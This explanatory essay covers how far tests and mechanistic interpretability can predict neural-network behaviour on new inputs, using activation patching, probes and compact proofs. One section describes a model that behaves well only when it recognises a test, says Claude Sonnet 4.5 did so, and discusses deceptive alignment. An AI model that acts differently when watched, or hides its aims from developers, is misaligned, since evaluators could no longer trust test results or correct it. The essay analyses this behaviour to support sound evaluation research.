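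In one task, the model had to say whether the price of an item was between two amounts. Earlier research had found activations that represent whether the price is above the lower amount and below the upper one. To check a new question, the researchers copied these activations from that question into the model while it answered older questions it was known to get right. If the answers changed as the algorithm implied, they predicted that the model's answer to the new question was correct.

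The table compares this method with three others. Each score is the chance that a method ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one. The researchers developed the methods on prices in dollars and then replaced the dollar sign with the lira sign, which reduced the model's own accuracy from 96% to 91%.

| Method | Dollars | Lira |
|---|---|---|
| How confident the model is in its answer | 0.79 | 0.63 |
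| A probe on the end of the question | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| A probe on the activations used in the algorithm | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Copying those activations into other questions | 0.91 | 0.86 |

Probes looked like the best predictors until the currency in the inputs changed. After that, even probes that read the right activations were not reliable enough. Copying activations to check whether they still had the same effect on the output worked better, giving the best predictions in eight of ten such changes across five tasks.

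The advantage was smaller where the researchers knew less about the mechanism. On familiar exam questions from many subjects, the model's own confidence was a slightly better guide, scoring 0.81 against 0.79. The method has to run the model on each new input, so it can flag a doubtful answer but can't identify in advance which inputs will cause trouble. It might still catch a one-in-a-million exception if the model stops using its normal mechanism on that input.

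Researchers have sometimes used a mechanism to predict failures. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study of a counting task, in which Wes Gurnee and others inspected a model's attention patterns, worked out what kind of input should mislead it, and confirmed the prediction. The mechanism view depends on successes like this, in which researchers identify a failure before it happens.

Other mechanistic claims have not held up as well. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature involved in a model's refusals that researchers found in chat conversations but that did not carry over to ordinary web text. The paper also gives a hypothetical example of a translation model trained on texts in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose the Spanish masculine "el" could respond to doctors or to men,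 and researchers could not tell which by experimenting on similar texts. They would have to try sentences about women doctors or men with other jobs. Claims about a neuron, like rules about outputs, are therefore limited by the range of inputs tested.

### Models that recognise a test

The 3/n rule assumes that tests are a fair sample of what the network will do in use. This assumption is false for a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

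Suppose a model misbehaves in a share r of ordinary conversations but never when it recognises a test, and that it recognises a share q of the tests. Testers will then observe misbehaviour at a rate of

(1 − q) × r.

If r is 8% and the model recognises nine tests out of ten, the testers will see a rate of 0.8%. If it recognises every test, they will see a rate of zero, and running more tests will only make them more confident in the wrong figure. With three million tests, they would probably find an exception that occurs once in a million conversations, but they would never find this one using tests the model recognises, even though it occurs in 8% of ordinary conversations.

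MDL again favours the wrong rule if a model behaves well only when it recognises a test. The rule "it behaves well" predicts the same test results as "it behaves well when it recognises a test", and it is shorter. As with the brackets, testers need inputs for which the two rules predict different behaviour. Here, those are inputs that the model doesn't recognise as tests, which become harder to produce as models get better at recognising tests. Testers could study records of ordinary use instead, but people would already have been exposed to any misbehaviour they found.

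Barez and colleagues say that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves as its developers want during training while pursuing other aims. Researchers could reasonably respond by looking inside the model for signs that it has recognised a test. But, as with the neuron for doctors, those signs may instead reflect something else that accompanies recognition in the researchers' examples.

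### Which predictions people can trust

A compact rule can be trusted on new inputs if it was tested on a random sample of the inputs people will actually use and the network behaves the same way in tests as in use. The 3/n rule can then be used to estimate how far to trust the compact rule, which is often enough for routine forecasts. A compact rule also deserves more trust if it has passed tests chosen because competing rules predict different results, as counting did for 66 of the bracket networks. Claims such as "it has learned the law of gravitation" or "it behaves well" need this second kind of test, because they cover far more than the inputs people usually sample.

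For mechanistic accounts, the best evidence comes from checking that the mechanism still works when the inputs change. The account of how Llama compares prices passed such a test, and it predicted correct answers better than the model's confidence did. There is less reason to trust accounts based on simplified activations or on a feature found in one kind of text. Knowing part of a mechanism can therefore improve predictions about new inputs, but only if researchers have tested that knowledge on inputs unlike those they learned it from.

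Compact proofs are the only kind of mechanistic account that covers every possible input rather than a sample, but so far they exist only for very small networks. The cubic proof for the largest-number network still leaves about 790,000 of the 17 million possible sequences without a guarantee. Running 100,000 random tests would measure the network's overall accuracy much more precisely, to within about 0.02 percentage points. But the proof identifies particular sequences on which the network can't fail, and that guarantee holds even if people later use those sequences far more often than the testers did.
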